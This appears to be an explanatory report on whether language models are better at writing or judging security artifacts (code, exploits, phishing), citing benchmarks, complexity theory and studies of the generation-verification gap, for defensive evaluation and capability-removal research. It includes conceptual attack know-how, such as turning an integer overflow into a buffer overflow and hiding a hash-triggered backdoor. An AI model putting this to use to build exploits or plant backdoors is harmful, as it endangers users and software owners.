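# Generating versus judging: what language models can write and what they can recognize in security tasks

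## Generating and judging in security work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, in reply to written instructions. People in computer security use these models in two ways. In generation, a model produces an artifact, such as a program, a working attack or a phishing message (an email meant to trick its reader). In judging, which researchers also call discrimination or validation, a model decides whether an existing artifact has some property, such as being vulnerable or malicious.

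A model can be good at generating but not judging, or the reverse. It may write code with a flaw that it would notice if shown the code again, or notice a flaw that it could not exploit. Which ability is stronger matters to programmers who let a model check its own work. It also matters to developers who want a model to help defenders without helping attackers, since this only works if the model can recognize flaws without being able to exploit them.

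### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guide page from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, defines the term more broadly as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. Coding mistakes, design decisions, and changes in a program's surroundings can all create vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorized. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a set of teaching definitions, distinguishes an exploit, the tool, from an attack, the act of harming a system. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability or makes it less serious.

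One line of code shows how much generating and judging differ. To store n whole numbers of 4 bytes each, a program written in C can request the bytes it needs with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found this line in code from all seven language models they tested.

Suppose the program does this multiplication in 32 bits. The largest value that fits is 2^32 − 1, and C divides anything larger by 2^32 and keeps only the remainder. If n is 2^30 + 1, the true product is 2^32 + 4, so the remainder is 4. The program gets 4 bytes, enough for one number, but continues as if it had room for more than a billion.

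Programmers made this mistake in OpenSSH 3.3, a program for logging in to remote machines. MITRE's *CWE-190*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, reproduces a fragment of the code. When the count is exactly 2^30, the product wraps to 0, and the program then writes to a buffer that has no space in it.

### Writing code and reviewing code

The safe version needs one more line. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which publishes coding rules for C, recommends testing whether n is greater than `SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)` before multiplying. `SIZE_MAX` is the largest size the machine can represent. The test cannot wrap because it divides instead of multiplying. With 32-bit sizes, the limit is 2^30 − 1, so the program rejects our n. The 2023 version of C also has a built-in multiplication that reports when the result does not fit.

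The guard is easy to write but hard to remember to include, because the request usually has nothing to do with security. One of Blain and Noiseux's prompts asked for a function that reads n integers and returns them as an array, and a function without the guard does this correctly for every ordinary n.

A reviewer has to notice that the guard is missing and then decide whether it matters. That depends on who chooses n, whether earlier code already limits it, and what machine the code runs on. If n is an unsigned 32-bit number and sizes have 64 bits, the product always fits and the same line is harmless. A careful writer can add the guard without knowing any of this, but a reviewer who flags every unguarded multiplication will raise a lot of false alarms. SEI does not treat this kind of wrapping as automatically repairable, since programmers sometimes want it and a mechanical fix would break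 correct code.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding weaknesses in software, from exploit development, which is using a known weakness to make unauthorized behavior possible. An attack needs both, but Epoch AI warns against conflating them.

In the example, discovery means picking out this allocation from a large body of code and recognizing that an outsider could supply a huge n. The program will then write past the allocated 4 bytes and over whatever sits next to them in memory. MITRE's *CWE-680*, the catalogue's entry for an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow, lists consequences ranging from a crash to the execution of unauthorized code. A crash is the easiest to cause. To gain control, an attacker must overwrite something the program later uses to decide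 what to do next with chosen data, without crashing the program first. Modern systems also have defences that make memory harder to predict or misuse. Noticing and adding the missing guard requires none of this knowledge.

Finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it can be years apart. In 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski found three vulnerabilities in qmail, a mail program with a high reputation for security. Its creator, Daniel J. Bernstein, replied that nobody could exploit them in a default installation, because the default settings severely limited the affected process's memory, and the flaws remained in the code. In 2020 researchers at the security company Qualys discovered that the flaws also affected a second process, which had no such limit by default, and wrote a reliable exploit for one of them. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport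 agent allows RCE* (2020), the exploit needed 8 gigabytes of memory and let an attacker run commands as almost any user of the machine.

Guninski's finding was correct for all of those fifteen years. People misjudged a separate question, whether the flaw was usable, and it took an exploit to settle it. This suggests that generating and judging are less independent than their definitions imply. Epoch AI similarly suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reports few false vulnerabilities partly because it is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real.

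Published results use "finding" to mean different things. Some tests only require the model to say whether a short function has a flaw. Others count a flaw as found only if the model makes the program crash, so their detection scores partly measure generation.

### Writing an attack and recognizing one

In the third pair, the object is the attack itself, such as a phishing email, a malicious program, or the traces an intruder leaves in a network's logs. Recognizing an attack may not involve a software flaw. A phishing email, for example, deceives a person, and a filter can catch it without anyone inspecting any code.

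Attack and defence do not correspond neatly to generation and judging. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that Epoch AI collected, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence. In it, a model receives reports about known threats and writes detection rules, which then run on activity logs. The model's task is generation, even though the rules it writes are used to recognize attacks.

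The first two pairs are the easiest to mix up, because both involve a model "generating" something dangerous. But a model that leaves out the guard has failed to generate the sound program somebody wanted, while a model that writes a working exploit has succeeded. If a study finds that models write insecure code and then spot the flaws on review, it has found that they judge better than they generate in ordinary programming. We can't infer from this whether the same models are bad at writing exploits, because a model could easily be careless with array sizes and very good at breaking other people's programs. Blain and Noiseux make this distinction about their own work, which concerns everyday code and not help for attackers.

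### Recall and the false-positive rate

Evaluating a judge requires both its recall, which is the share of vulnerable or malicious items it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Both are needed because a program that answers "vulnerable" every time has perfect recall but also flags every harmless item.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) showed how close real models come to that program. They gave models pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. On 1,000 such pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged both functions 81.9% of the time, only the vulnerable one 11.1% of the time and only the fixed one 1.9% of the time. Its recall was therefore 93% and its false-positive rate about 84%. At those rates, a model judging 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, would catch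 93 of the vulnerable ones and raise about 8,300 false alarms.

Many studies report F1, a single score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.67, the same score a program that flags everything would get when half the items are vulnerable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1, 0.63, but was better at telling the two versions apart. Recall minus the false-positive rate was about 16 points for Opus and about 9 for GPT-5.2, and would be zero for the program that flags everything.

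These results probably understate the models' ability somewhat. The models received each function alone, and Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an earlier manual inspection that found many functions were vulnerable only because of the code that calls them. A reviewer who cannot see where n comes from would likewise struggle to judge whether the allocation is safe.

A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) credited a model with catching a vulnerability only if it identified the actual mechanism. Across ten models, fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable code and its patched version.

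### Two meanings of asymmetry

Researchers use "asymmetry" between generating and judging to mean two different things. One is a difference in performance, where a model does better at one task than at the other. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is an early and much broader example, covering text and images. Its hypothesis is that if a model and a human generate equally well, the human will judge clearly better. Because this compares models with people, a model could fit the hypothesis and still score higher at judging than at generating, as the image models in that study did.

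The other meaning is a model's disagreement with itself. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give the example of ChatGPT answering "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They call the rate of agreement generator-validator consistency. If a model only checked answers it had given as correct, it could get a perfect score by approving everything. For some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore chose at random whether to ask the model for a right or a wrong answer. The model counted as consistent if it approved the answers it gave when asked for a right one and rejected those it gave when asked for a wrong one. For other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer out of two in random order. Guessing gives 50% under either method, and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 76%.

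When a model's writing and judging disagree, a consistency score alone cannot show which one is wrong. If the model writes the unguarded allocation and then flags it, its judging is better than its writing. If it writes the guarded version and flags that, its judging is worse. Both cases count as inconsistent. A model that writes the unguarded allocation and approves it is consistent but wrong both times.

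Some disagreement is harmless in any case. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that a model asked to name a noble gas should say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although a good judge would accept both. The probability of producing an answer reflects how common the answer is as well as whether it is right. For an idealized rational agent they derive the relation

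p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

where p_V is the probability that the agent judges an answer correct, p_G the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and p_G′ the probability that it gives it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r compares how readily the agent says the answer in the two situations, and they treat it as roughly 1. Dividing by p_G′ then cancels most of the effect of sheer familiarity. Real language models are not rational agents, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, but the relation explains why raw generating and judging probabilities should not be expected to match.

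### Why the scores do not compare directly

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 70% of functions and writes working exploits for 30% of known flaws. These scores don't show that it judges better than it generates, because random guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right if half the functions are vulnerable, but would produce essentially no working exploits.

Correcting for luck does not fully solve the problem, because a list of options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick correct answers without seeing the questions. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question. When they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had models write their own answers, accuracy fell by over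 20%. Changing the wrong options can also change a judging score. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

Similar scores for writing and judging answers can mislead, because a model may not succeed on the same problems in both. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that one model got about 52% right when it wrote its own answers and about 50% right when it judged each option separately, but there was only modest overlap in which problems it got right.

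The number of attempts also matters. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's test on 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) gives a model eight attempts at each exploit. That is reasonable for exploits, since an attacker can try each one and keep whichever works. But on a yes/no question, two attempts cover every possible answer.

How well a model judges code depends on how its judgment is measured. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested how often six open models ranked a vulnerable function above its patched version. The models' written verdicts were right 50% to 57% of the time, close to guessing. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, was right 81% to 82% of the time. Part of the probe's accuracy came from cues such as length, but it still reached 78% on pairs of matched length. Ranking two functions is easier than giving a verdict on one, so this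 does not make the models good reviewers, but it does mean that a poor verdict is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Removing one ability and keeping the other

The practical question is whether a developer can remove a model's ability to write exploits while keeping its ability to recognize attacks. The developer might use data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, or unlearning, which changes the model after training so that it loses an ability.

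Turning an integer overflow into control of a program takes knowledge of memory and defences that a reviewer doesn't need, so there is at least something separate to remove. This gives some reason to hope that a model could lose the ability to write exploits and still review code. The qmail case is evidence against this, because deciding which flaws are dangerous may depend on being able to work out how an attack would go. A model that has lost that ability might still notice missing guards but be worse at judging which ones matter.

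A test of removal can avoid much of the trouble with comparing scores by measuring each ability on the same tasks before and after the change. It still has to report false positives, because a model that began flagging everything after the change would keep its recall but be useless to a defender.

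## What theory predicts about which task is harder

Theory gives reasons to expect either generating or judging to be harder. Most of the arguments are sound, but each applies to fewer pairs of tasks than it first appears to, so we have to check which security tasks it fits.

### Checking a solution and finding one

The oldest argument that judging is easier is that checking a proposed solution can take much less work than finding one. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up all 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. But no known method for finding such a group is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

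A fast method may exist that everyone has missed, and whether one does is the question of P versus NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in such time. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. The companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow some NP problems must be. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the new proofs.

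This argument fits exploits well. Writing one may take a long search, but we can check it by running it against the target on an isolated machine. A code reviewer, however, usually has no exploit to check and has to decide whether any harmful input to the program exists, which is much harder than testing one.

Anyone with a perfect reviewer could use it to find the harmful input. Suppose inputs are 32 bits long and the reviewer says that the program is vulnerable. We add a line that makes the program stop safely unless the first bit is 0, and ask again. If the answer is still "vulnerable", some harmful input starts with 0. Otherwise they all start with 1. We fix that bit and repeat for the next, so we have the whole input after 32 questions. Trying inputs blindly might take 4 billion runs. So P versus NP gives us a reason to think that checking an exploit is easier than writing one, but no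 reason to think that reviewing code is easier than attacking it.

The argument also concerns the best possible methods as problems grow, and a particular model may lack a good method even for a small problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models solve 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid and then judge their own solutions. General Sudoku is a standard case where solving is thought to be much harder than checking, yet only the largest models gained from discarding the solutions they judged wrong. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, an open model, solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 percentage points, while the 7-billion version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models were trained on plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

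### A short verdict and a long exploit

A verdict can be a single bit, while an exploit is a long sequence in which every step must work. If an exploit has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exploit works about 12% of the time (0.9^20). To succeed half the time, the model would have to get each step right about 96.6% of the time.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a similar explanation for reasoning problems. A generator has to find a consistent chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while a judge only has to check a chain it is given.

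This helps less when the judge sees no chain, because the reasoning behind a yes-or-no verdict may be as long as the exploit. To decide whether an outsider can supply the huge n from our allocation example, a reviewer may have to follow n through 20 earlier steps of the program, and can go wrong at any of them.

Errors also compound when a judge has to clear many harmless items. Suppose a reviewer correctly clears 99% of safe functions. The probability that the reviewer raises no false alarms on a safe program with 200 functions is then 0.99^200 = 0.13, about the same as the chance of completing the 20-step exploit.

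### Learning only the boundary

A classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, needs only information that distinguishes the classes. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one you care about. To sort phishing from ordinary email, a classifier might only need to check whether a link leads to the company it names. Someone writing a phishing email also needs a plausible story, a suitable tone and a reason for the reader to hurry.

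Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found an exception to Vapnik's advice. They compared logistic regression, which learns the boundary between classes directly, with naive Bayes, which learns how often each feature occurs in each class and uses those frequencies to classify. Logistic regression makes fewer errors if it has enough training examples. But naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error rate with far fewer examples, because the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. A defender with only a few examples of a new attack might therefore do better with a classifier that models each class, as naive Bayes does. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, revisited the comparison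 for simple classifiers trained on the internal features of large pretrained models, which is also how a probe works.

Ng and Jordan compare two methods of judging, although people sometimes cite their result as evidence about generating versus judging. Naive Bayes is called "generative" only because it models each class. It treats the features within a class as independent, so an email generated from it would be a jumble of typical words.

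Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compare the two tasks more directly, using the example of a maze. A judge of routes can learn from a few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, ranked above routes that fail, while a walker has to learn the right direction at every cell. One would expect judging to take fewer examples to learn, but the standard proof assumes that the learner has fewer possible judges than possible walkers to choose from. That assumption fails when developers use the same kind of network for both, as they often do. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging can still be easier to learn, because large networks tend to settle on simple functions even when they could represent complicated ones. On a summarization task, a judge much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a judge the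 same size as the writing model. This result fits their explanation, although a good summary is probably easier to recognize than a safe program.

### From a model of attacks to a judge, and back

A model that knows how people write attacks might seem to get recognition for free. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an item x,

P(attack | x) = P(x | attack) · P(attack) / [P(x | attack) · P(attack) + P(x | harmless) · P(harmless)]

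A model of attacks gives only P(x | attack), the probability that an attack looks like x. Judging whether x is an attack also depends on how often harmless items look like x and how common attacks are.

Suppose that half of all malicious scripts download a second file and run it, and that one script in 1,000 is malicious. If 1% of harmless scripts do the same, because installers and updaters work this way, a script that does it is malicious with probability 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00999), or about 5%. If only one harmless script in 100,000 does it, the probability is 98%. The two cases differ only in how often harmless scripts behave this way. A language model could therefore write malicious scripts expertly and still filter them badly if it has learned little about routine system administration.

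Turning a judge into a generator requires search. Chandak and colleagues describe the simplest procedure, which is to draw candidates at random until the judge accepts one. If S is the set of all candidates and A the set of correct ones, this takes |S| / |A| attempts on average. If only one 20-byte string is correct, the average is 256^20, or about 10^48 attempts, which is infeasible even with a perfect judge.

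A language model's attempts are better than random guesses, though. If 12% of its exploits work, a perfect judge will find a working one after about eight attempts on average. So adding a judge can make a mediocre exploit writer dangerous, but it won't help much if the model can't write exploits at all.

Experiments with trained models are consistent with this. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a small language model to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. The model learned to judge routes without learning to generate valid ones, even though its judgments were based on the probabilities it gave to each route. By contrast, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models only to judge their own solutions improved their problem solving about as much as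 training them to solve problems. Those models could already solve some of the problems, so better judgment had correct solutions to build on. Keeping recognition while removing exploit writing is therefore likely to be easier if the model starts out unable to write exploits.

### One bad input, or every input

One argument that judging is harder is that it takes more to prove a program safe than to prove it vulnerable. One bad input proves that a program is vulnerable, but proving it safe requires showing that no input is bad. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, points out that testing can prove only that a program is vulnerable, because a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. His examples include Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders. Developers had tested it with automatically generated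 inputs for years, but only a careful manual audit found a division by zero that an attacker could have used to shut it down.

Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, limits any method of judging programs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

No procedure can correctly judge, for every program, whether it ever writes past the end of a buffer. Suppose we had such a procedure. Given any program P and an input for it, we could write a new program that runs P on that input inside a safe simulator and then, if P finishes, writes past the end of a buffer. The new program has a memory error exactly when P finishes, so we could use the procedure to determine whether any program finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

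If a program is vulnerable, a search that keeps trying more inputs and running the program longer on each will eventually find an input that triggers the flaw, but if the program is safe, the search will never end. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the search would end, but trying every possible 8-byte input at a billion runs per second would take about 585 years.

Tools that analyze code without running it have to accept errors. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) describes the usual tradeoff between missing flaws and raising false alarms. The same limit applies to recognizing malicious programs. Böhme cites Fred Cohen's proof that no algorithm can detect malware in general. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues from Rice's theorem that we should not expect a complete list of the flaws in our software.

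Rice's theorem applies to human reviewers as much as to models, and it does not make individual programs hard to judge. We had no trouble judging the unguarded allocation, for example. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a program that prints endless modules from one template, each with the same five flaws, and anyone who reads the template knows that every module is vulnerable.

A proof of safety covers only the properties that people thought to specify. In Böhme's account, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does not leak information. The program had 8,700 lines and the proof had 200,000. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in timing, appeared four years later, and the proof did not cover it. People judging a program's safety cannot rule out attacks they have not imagined, so an attacker needs to think of only one that they missed.

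### Choosing your own problem

Writers also have the advantage of choosing what they write. Chandak and colleagues compare generation to throwing a dart. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge can be hard to locate. A programmer can stay well inside the safe region by using a guard, a fixed size or a language that checks memory accesses, while a reviewer has to judge whatever code they are given, including code near the edge of that region.

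Someone who plants a flaw has the same advantage. A programmer could hide a back door that opens when the input's cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of the input, equals a stored value. The programmer chooses the secret input first and then computes its hash, which is easy. A reviewer can see the comparison but can't practically work out which input satisfies it. In *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, Abadi, Allender and colleagues studied programs that similarly produce a problem together with its solution, so that an adversary who sees only the problem often fails to solve it. Such a generator has to solve only the problems it made itself, as Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999) note in *Complexity of Generating Test Instances*.

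*The Complexity of Distributions* gives a small example of how much easier generating can be than judging. The task is to produce a random string of bits and a label, which is one more bit indicating whether the number of ones in the string is odd. A generator can take random bits x₁, …, xₙ and output the string x₁, x₁+x₂, x₂+x₃, and so on up to xₙ₋₁+xₙ, where 1+1 counts as 0. When the bits of this string are added up, everything cancels except xₙ, so xₙ is the correct label. Each output bit depends on at most two of the random bits. But a judge given somebody else's string has to use every bit to determine whether the number of ones is odd, and small circuits of fixed depth provably can't do that.

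Either generating or judging can be the harder task. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes cases where a learner can efficiently calculate how probable an item is but can't efficiently produce items with those probabilities. Michael Kearns and colleagues had earlier found cases of the opposite kind.

### Feedback

A model that can run its attempts gets information from each failure. The earlier 20-byte string takes about 10^48 random attempts to find, but if the target also reveals whether each byte is right before the attacker moves on to the next, the attacker needs at most 20 × 256 = 5,120 attempts. Real programs rarely reveal this much, but a crash at a particular address still gives an attacker more information than knowing only that the attempt failed.

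Feedback also weakens the argument from length. If the model can test each of its 20 steps and independently retry any that fails once, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% per step, and from 12% to 82% for the whole exploit. A model that misunderstands the target will probably misunderstand it again, so real retries are seldom independent and 82% is somewhat too high.

A reviewer who only reads the code gets no feedback on the verdict, so a mistaken "safe" looks the same as a correct one. Letting the reviewer run the program helps mainly with "unsafe" verdicts, because a crash confirms a flaw but even a hundred runs without one are weak evidence that the code is safe.

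### What next-token training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This rewards the model for producing typical text but teaches judging only indirectly, for example through code reviews in the data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, nevertheless proved that generating without errors is at least as hard as a certain kind of judging. They turn the model into a judge by looking at the probability it gives each text. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. The judge calls a text valid if the model would produce it with probability above 1/|E|. Its test is half valid training text and half errors drawn evenly from E. Then

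generation error rate ≥ 2 · (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's total probability for the texts above the threshold is from the true one. The last two terms are often small. The factor 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. A model whose probabilities misjudge 10% of the test will therefore produce errors roughly 20% of the time or more.

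The proof assumes that all the training text is valid, which is false for security because real training data contains many unguarded allocations. A model that reproduces one is doing what it was trained to do. The judge in the theorem would also classify it as valid, because it treats probable text as valid. This could explain why Blain and Noiseux found the same unsafe line in code from every model they tested. The theorem also covers only judgments computed from the model's probabilities. A model asked for a verdict in words has to generate it, and that verdict may be less accurate than one computed from its probabilities.

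### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often call judging "verification", and Song and colleagues gave the gap between the two tasks a formal definition. Let f be the generator, g the judge, and J(f) the average score of f's answers. The judge gives each answer a score û, and a rule w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

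where f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after this reweighting. In words, the gap is how much better the answers get when the judge filters them. When f and g are the same model, it measures how much the model can improve by checking its own work.

Suppose a model answers one question many times and is right 40% of the time. When it judges those answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 73% of the answers it keeps are right and the gap is 33 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. Here that is 33 out of 60 points, or 55%.

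A positive gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a single question it means only that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose we took the paired functions from Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, half of them vulnerable, and discarded every function that GPT-5.2 flagged. By their figures, about 16% of the safe functions and 7% of the vulnerable ones would remain, raising the share of safe code from 50% to about 70%. The gap would be 20 points, even though the judge flagged 84% of the safe functions. We would also lose 88% of the code, which the definition of the gap doesn't take into account.

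The gap also depends on the generator. Song and colleagues found that, with a fixed judge, it shrinks as the generator gets stronger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to notice. On trivia questions, it was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, which they had expected because a model has either learned a fact or hasn't.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines the gap differently and does find one for facts. It compares how often a model produces the right answer with how well the model judges answers that a user proposes, after subtracting from the judging score what the model could get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge must exceed 90% accuracy to score above zero. In the paper's experiments with invented facts, models could recognize a fact before they could recall it. This doesn't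 contradict the trivia result, because a model may recognize the right answer when a user proposes it but never produce that answer itself, in which case filtering its own answers won't help.

Davidson and colleagues also separate these factual gaps from computational ones, where finding the answer takes work, and aesthetic ones, where people recognize quality that they can't produce. Security tasks involve all three. Remembering that a function is unsafe is factual, building an exploit is largely computational, and telling whether a phishing email will convince its reader is closer to aesthetic. With factual gaps, a model can also be better at producing the right answer than at judging answers. After training on a changed fact, their models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model might similarly learn to write the currently recommended code but still approve an older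 version now known to be flawed.

### When each direction is predicted

| Condition | Judging should be easier when | Generating should be easier when |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | the generator gets one blind attempt, or the judge can run the finished artifact | the generator can test and revise its attempts, and the judge can only read |
| Length of the solution | many steps must all work, and the judge can see them | the artifact is short, or the judge has to reconstruct the steps |
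| Size of the search space | working answers are rare among the candidates | many answers work, and the generator may choose any of them |
| Harmless cases | the judge only has to confirm a particular flaw or attack | the judge also has to clear large numbers of harmless items |

For phishing, most of these conditions make generation easier than judging. An email is short, many different emails would work, and the judge has to let ordinary mail through. The prediction is less clear for ordinary code. A programmer can choose an obviously safe design, while a reviewer has to handle any design. But next-token training does little to steer a model toward the safe design, so the model may leave out a check that it would notice was missing if it reviewed the code.

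For exploits, which task is harder depends on the setup. Writing a long exploit in one attempt should be harder than running it to check whether it works. But writing an exploit while testing each step should be easier than certifying, from reading alone, that a large program has no flaws.

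## Experiments on generating and judging outside security

For many tasks, theory does not settle whether generating or judging is harder, so researchers have measured both. Most used summaries, arithmetic and trivia, which are easier to mark than exploits. The models in the first experiments are several generations old and their scores are outdated, but the experimental designs are still relevant because tests on code and attacks can go wrong in the same ways.

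### Models compared with people

*The Generative AI Paradox* tested whether models judge worse than people who write equally well. In its selective tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, answered questions in their own words and also picked the right answers from lists. The questions came from 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarizing articles and continuing conversations. Crowd workers graded answers written by the models and by people, then did the picking task themselves. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model scored higher than people at writing but lower at picking, and on 7 sets both models did.

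People's accuracy also stayed high when the wrong summaries became subtle, while GPT-4's fell to 19%. The researchers made those summaries by swapping up to two names or other details in the source text and having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. To answer correctly, GPT-4 therefore had to choose a person's summary over a fluent one of its own, which may have lowered its score as much as the subtle errors did.

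In the interrogative tests, a model wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. Both models made frequent errors, and people did better on the same passages. The study assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Some of its hand-made examples are debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" and one of them, Bob, then sketches a house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions one time. The researchers marked this wrong, but many readers would accept it.

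When its instructions were precise, GPT-4 was often better at telling whether its text met them than at meeting them, the opposite of the paper's main result. One task asked for a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". A model that nearly always fails such tasks could score well at judging its text by always answering "no". An exploit is more like this sentence than like a summary, because one misplaced byte can ruin it, so the paper's main result may be a poor guide to exploits.

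The paper offers several explanations for the main result but tests none of them. Training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with reproduction. A model also learns from many writers, so it may pick up what a good answer usually looks like but miss the details that make a particular answer right. Its training data is so large that it can reuse existing solutions where a person would have to reason. Developers may also favour designs that generate well, because people find generation harder and will pay more for it.

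### Agreement between answers and verdicts

Li and colleagues compared a model's answers with its own judgments of them, so they needed no human standard. For example, a model writes a right and a wrong answer to 89541 − 9374 and then judges whether 80167 is correct. The researchers mixed right and wrong answers at random or shuffled the options, so a model that approves everything or always picks the first option scores only 50%.

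Li and colleagues measured agreement on six tasks, and then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, to agree with itself more often:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B | Alpaca-30B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | 67.7% | 75.6% | 62.9% | 96.5% |
| Changing one number to reach a target | 66.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 97.0% |
| Writing in keeping with a persona | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 98.0% |
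| Trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| Answering harmful questions harmlessly | not scored | not scored | 51.6% | 82.8% |

Alpaca reasoned step by step on the first two tasks. GPT-4's answers were almost always consistent with each other on trivia but barely more often than chance on the persona task, so a single average hides a large difference between tasks.

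Before the extra training, whether Alpaca was better at generating or judging depended on the task. In the number-changing task, a model might have to change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 so that the total is 52. The answer is to change the 4 to a 1. Finding this takes some search, while checking it takes one calculation. Alpaca's answers were right 44% of the time and its verdicts 97%. In style rewriting, its rewrites succeeded 89% of the time, but its verdicts were right only 75% of the time, even though guessing would get 50%.

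### Choosing among a model's own answers

The 97% and 44% are still hard to compare, because only one comes from a yes-or-no question. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had already put generating and judging on one scale in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They had an OpenAI model write two answers and choose the one it judged better, then measured its judging by how much better the chosen answers were than its average answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its two attempts are independent, random choices would leave it at 40% and perfect choices would raise it to 64% (1 − 0.6²). Choosing helped on every task that the model could do at all.

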